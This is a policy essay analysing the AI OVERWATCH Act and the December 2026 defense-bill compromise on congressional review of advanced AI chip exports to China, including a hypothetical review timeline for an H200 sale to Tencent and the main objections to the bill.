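Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 30 April with two more senators from each party. Its ban applies to chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, the upper limit in BIS's January rule. The H200 is below that limit and AMD's MI325X is just below it, while a Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000. The bill also bans much weaker chips if companies first marketed them after 1 January 2026, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just under the limit.

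The Senate bill requires tougher certifications than the House bill. Officials would have to state that the government has "no information indicating" that the buyer helps China's military or intelligence services, and that the sale will not harm national security. The bill also extends the wait to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, so that an administration can't use up the review period during the summer recess.

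But the Senate bill has no procedure for disapproving a sale. Congress could still block a sale by passing an ordinary law, but no senator could force a vote on one. The bill is therefore closer to the 30-day notice that ECRA already requires for exports to state sponsors of terrorism than to arms-sale review.

In July Banks secured a place for the act in the Senate's defense bill. The summary in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes a ban that lasts 18 months and certifications that are milder than those in his April bill. Commerce would certify that a sale will not:

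- undermine American supply or divert the world's chipmaking capacity;
- violate existing controls on who may use the chips and for what;
- help unauthorized people use the chips remotely.

Tencent could satisfy the second of these, because being on the Pentagon's list does not bar it from receiving licensed chips. If the summary describes the text accurately, the certification changed from a near-ban on sales to large Chinese companies to a promise that BIS was following its own rules. For H200 sales, that change could matter more than whether Congress gets a special vote.

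| Version | Chips banned outright | Review of other chips | Special vote to block a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | None, apart from the temporary freeze | 30 days, with strict certifications | Yes |
| House Foreign Affairs, January 2026 | Blackwell class, for at least two years according to Meeks | Congressional review, with security conditions | Yes |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | Blackwell class and newer chips, with no end date | 30 days, or 60 in summer, with the strictest certifications | No |
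| Senate defense bill, July 2026 | The most advanced chips, for 18 months | Milder certifications | None in Banks's summary |
| Compromise, December 2026 | Blackwell class, for at least 18 months | 30 days | Reported, but the procedure is unclear |

#### The lobbying and the December compromise

The defense bill was also due to include two related measures. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same. *Tech* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, noted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three measures. Beijing objected within days, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

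Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for leaving the provisions out in his Townhall column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026). He wanted a defense bill that did not harm the AI chip industry.

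Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly taken a side until 3 December, when he signaled his support shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

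At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. Nvidia had less to lose by then, because it had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

Faisal describes the compromise as giving Congress "a 30-day window to block licences" for chips below the banned level. This could mean the House version, with a fast vote in the Senate, or only that BIS has to wait 30 days, during which Congress could pass a law. The negotiators' text did not appear to be public by 7 December, so it is also unclear whether they kept the clause terminating existing licenses.

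On that day IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measure, which he now called "SI Overwatch." He said over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. In the survey he cited, support for strict limits on selling the most advanced chips was slightly lower, at 57 percent, with 36 percent opposed, though 64 percent wanted chip trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage first.

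The review would become more important once the ban ends. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 and the ban lasts exactly 18 months, it will end in about June 2028, with seven months left in Trump's term. Blackwell chips would then presumably fall under the same 30-day review as the H200.

### Seventy-five thousand chips for Tencent

One of the approvals that Mast's committee disclosed in November let Nvidia sell 75,000 H200s to Tencent. Suppose H.R. 6875 had been law, the freeze was over, and BIS had decided on 2 March 2026 to approve this sale. (The dates are invented.)

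1. **2 March.** BIS sends the application, certifications and analyses to the two committees. It cannot issue the license before 1 April.
2. **3 March.** A senator introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the sale.
3. **13 March.** Senate Banking has not acted, so after ten days a supporter can move to take the resolution away from it. Opponents cannot filibuster. With 47 seats in March 2026, Democrats and their allies need four Republicans to reach a majority of 51.
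4. **25 March.** The House passes the resolution and sends it to Trump. It can vote quickly only if House Foreign Affairs has reported the resolution, so Mast has to cooperate.
5. **1 April.** The 30 days end. Trump has ten days to sign or veto, not counting Sundays, which gives him until 6 April. He does nothing, and BIS issues the license.
6. **6 April.** Trump vetoes the resolution. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, which means about 75 House Republicans and 20 Republican senators.

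The override would almost certainly fail. The Republicans on Mast's committee had just refused to endorse a statement that H200 sales endanger national security, even though the vote had no practical effect. Democrats will need fewer Republican votes in the new Congress, but winning over up to 13 Republican senators would still be difficult.

Both chambers would have had to pass the resolution by 19 March to make Trump decide on it before the license could be issued, and even then there would have been no time for an override vote. The bill bars a license automatically only if Congress enacts the resolution within the 30 days. But a resolution that became law in May could probably still stop any chips that Nvidia had not yet shipped. Nvidia would deliver an order of this size over months, so a late override could still prevent some of the sale.

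Neither the House bill as introduced nor the April Senate bill lets the president skip the wait by declaring an emergency, as he can for arms sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has used that power for sales to Israel and the Gulf states. Negotiators had little reason to add such a clause for AI chips, since it is hard to think of an emergency that would require China to get them within a month.

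### The objections

#### The president's freedom to bargain

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill before the January vote. Roll Call reported that he shared a post on X claiming the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China," and added, "Correct." The post also blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, although Mast was a Republican chairman and the bill had 15 Republican cosponsors. One of those cosponsors, Bill Huizenga, alleged that people were being paid to oppose it.

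Mast answered that he was building on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. He wrote that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s, but "I advise the opposite." In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee also argued that Congress has reviewed arms sales since 1976 and that the same principle covers any technology that shifts military power.

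Sacks had a point about bargaining. If Trump offered H200s in a trade negotiation, Beijing would know that Congress might delay the sale or make it politically embarrassing. But a president can also cite resistance in Congress to ask for more, and his veto would nearly always let him complete the sale. The ban on Blackwell chips limits his freedom much more than the review does, and Banks presents that ban as Trump's own policy.

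#### Thirty more days

Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present" in January, worried that the review would delay chip production. Nvidia has reason to want certainty before it orders chips for a single market, since it lost $4.5 billion on H20s it could no longer sell. The average license took 62 days in 2025, so another 30 days would lengthen the process by about half.

The bill's sponsors see little harm in delaying chip sales to China. Meeks praised the bill partly because it "would delay those sales." The sponsors also point to the exemption for trusted companies, which would speed up exports to friendlier countries, where Nvidia does far more business than in China.

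Issa suggested moving the review to the beginning of the application process, so that it would run alongside the departments' own reviews. That would remove most of the delay, but Congress would be reviewing applications before any decision had been made, with no license conditions to examine and nothing for officials to certify. Members would also spend time on applications that BIS would reject anyway. A better compromise might be to send Congress the application when it arrives and keep a shorter wait, perhaps 15 days, after the certifications.

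#### Trade secrets

Notices would put more copies of sensitive files in Congress. Each notice would show how many chips a Chinese company wanted and name the company, information that would interest Nvidia's competitors and the Chinese government. The usual comparison with arms sales is less helpful on this point because missile buyers are normally governments and the sales are often already public.

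The sponsors could reply that the two committees can already demand these files, and that ECRA's confidentiality rules should apply because the new section would be part of that law. But a senator who wants to block a sale to Tencent has to introduce a public resolution identifying the sale, and those rules forbid members to disclose confidential licensing information unless the full committee decides to. Neither bill addresses this conflict, so the final text should specify what a resolution may reveal, perhaps the buyer and the type of chip but not the quantity.

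#### Congress as a regulator

Issa objected more broadly that the bill "begins to put us into the position of being a regulator," and that Congress is not a good one. Members might object to a sale to win an unrelated favor, as has happened with arms sales. Companies would have a reason to lobby members and donate to them over sales to individual customers.

Mast replied that he would have no business reviewing the sales if the chips were only for video games, but that this was "about the future of military warfare." The small number of applications also supports the sponsors' case. BIS approved the nearly 880,000 chips through 21 applications, out of the tens of thousands of all kinds it handles each year, and Congress could manage 21 notices in five months. But a senator who forced a vote on every one could take up a lot of floor time, since the arms-sale rules allow ten hours of debate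 on each resolution.

Chip licensing is already political, though it is reasonable to worry that congressional review would make it more so. Trump announced the H200 policy himself and attached a 25 percent charge to it, and Nvidia reportedly helped shape the rules before they came out. Congressional review would involve more politicians, including some from the other party.

#### Markets and supporters

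FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the think tank FDD, answered the commercial objections by arguing that American companies should not have to "wait in line behind customers in countries of concern." Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative group American Compass, warned against giving up an enormous lead "for short-term profit" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*, 2025).

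The committee called these and other supporters "industry groups," but most are advocacy organizations and think tanks. Exiger is a business, but it sells software for checking supply chains, not chips, and might gain customers from stricter rules. The bill therefore has less support among chipmakers than the committee's description suggests.

### What notice would change without a vote

The most useful change would be earlier notice to Congress. Under H.R. 6875, the House Foreign Affairs Committee would have received each of the 21 applications before approval, without having to know about it and request it.

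Early notice would probably make the most difference for obscure buyers. If a committee had received the names of Maginfra and New Matrix, the suspected smuggling fronts, a month before a license was issued, its staff could have asked BIS whether anyone had visited the companies. An official who would be embarrassed by the answer has good reason to withdraw the application quietly, without a vote. Notice would probably matter less for Tencent, because the government already knows who it is and an administration that has decided to sell to it will expect complaints.

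With notice, Congress would also see the reasoning behind a sale, which the November release did not include. The under secretary has to coordinate the certifications with the other departments, so members could ask the Defense Department whether it agreed with the certifications. BIS could still overrule Defense, because "in coordination with" doesn't require consent, but it would know that the committees might find out before the license was issued.

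A committee chair might also persuade BIS to delay licenses voluntarily, as the State Department often has with arms sales. That practice took decades to develop and depends on the department's goodwill. BIS has no such practice, and the current administration has ignored congressional holds on arms for Israel. From January, Democratic chairs could offer something in return, such as support for the larger budget BIS wants.

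The history of computer exports gives some reason for caution about relying on notices to Congress. Notices of those exports held up sales because one agency's objection automatically triggered a license review. Congress's own waiting period had no such trigger and stopped nothing. Members notified about chip licenses could likewise object without any automatic effect.

H.R. 6875 offers one way to resist a poor report. The 30 days begin when the committees receive "the certification required," which includes the supporting analyses. If BIS sent a page of assurances with no analysis, a chairman could argue that the 30 days had not begun. BIS could disagree and issue the license anyway, and probably no one could take the dispute to court. Congress could strengthen its position by stating in the final text that an incomplete notice does not start the 30 days, and by asking GAO to check the first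 few certifications.

Even complete notices would not cover smuggled chips or chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely. The compromise reportedly addresses remote access, with language backed by Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania. BIS may have few notices to send while Nvidia isn't shipping H200s and Beijing discourages companies from buying them.
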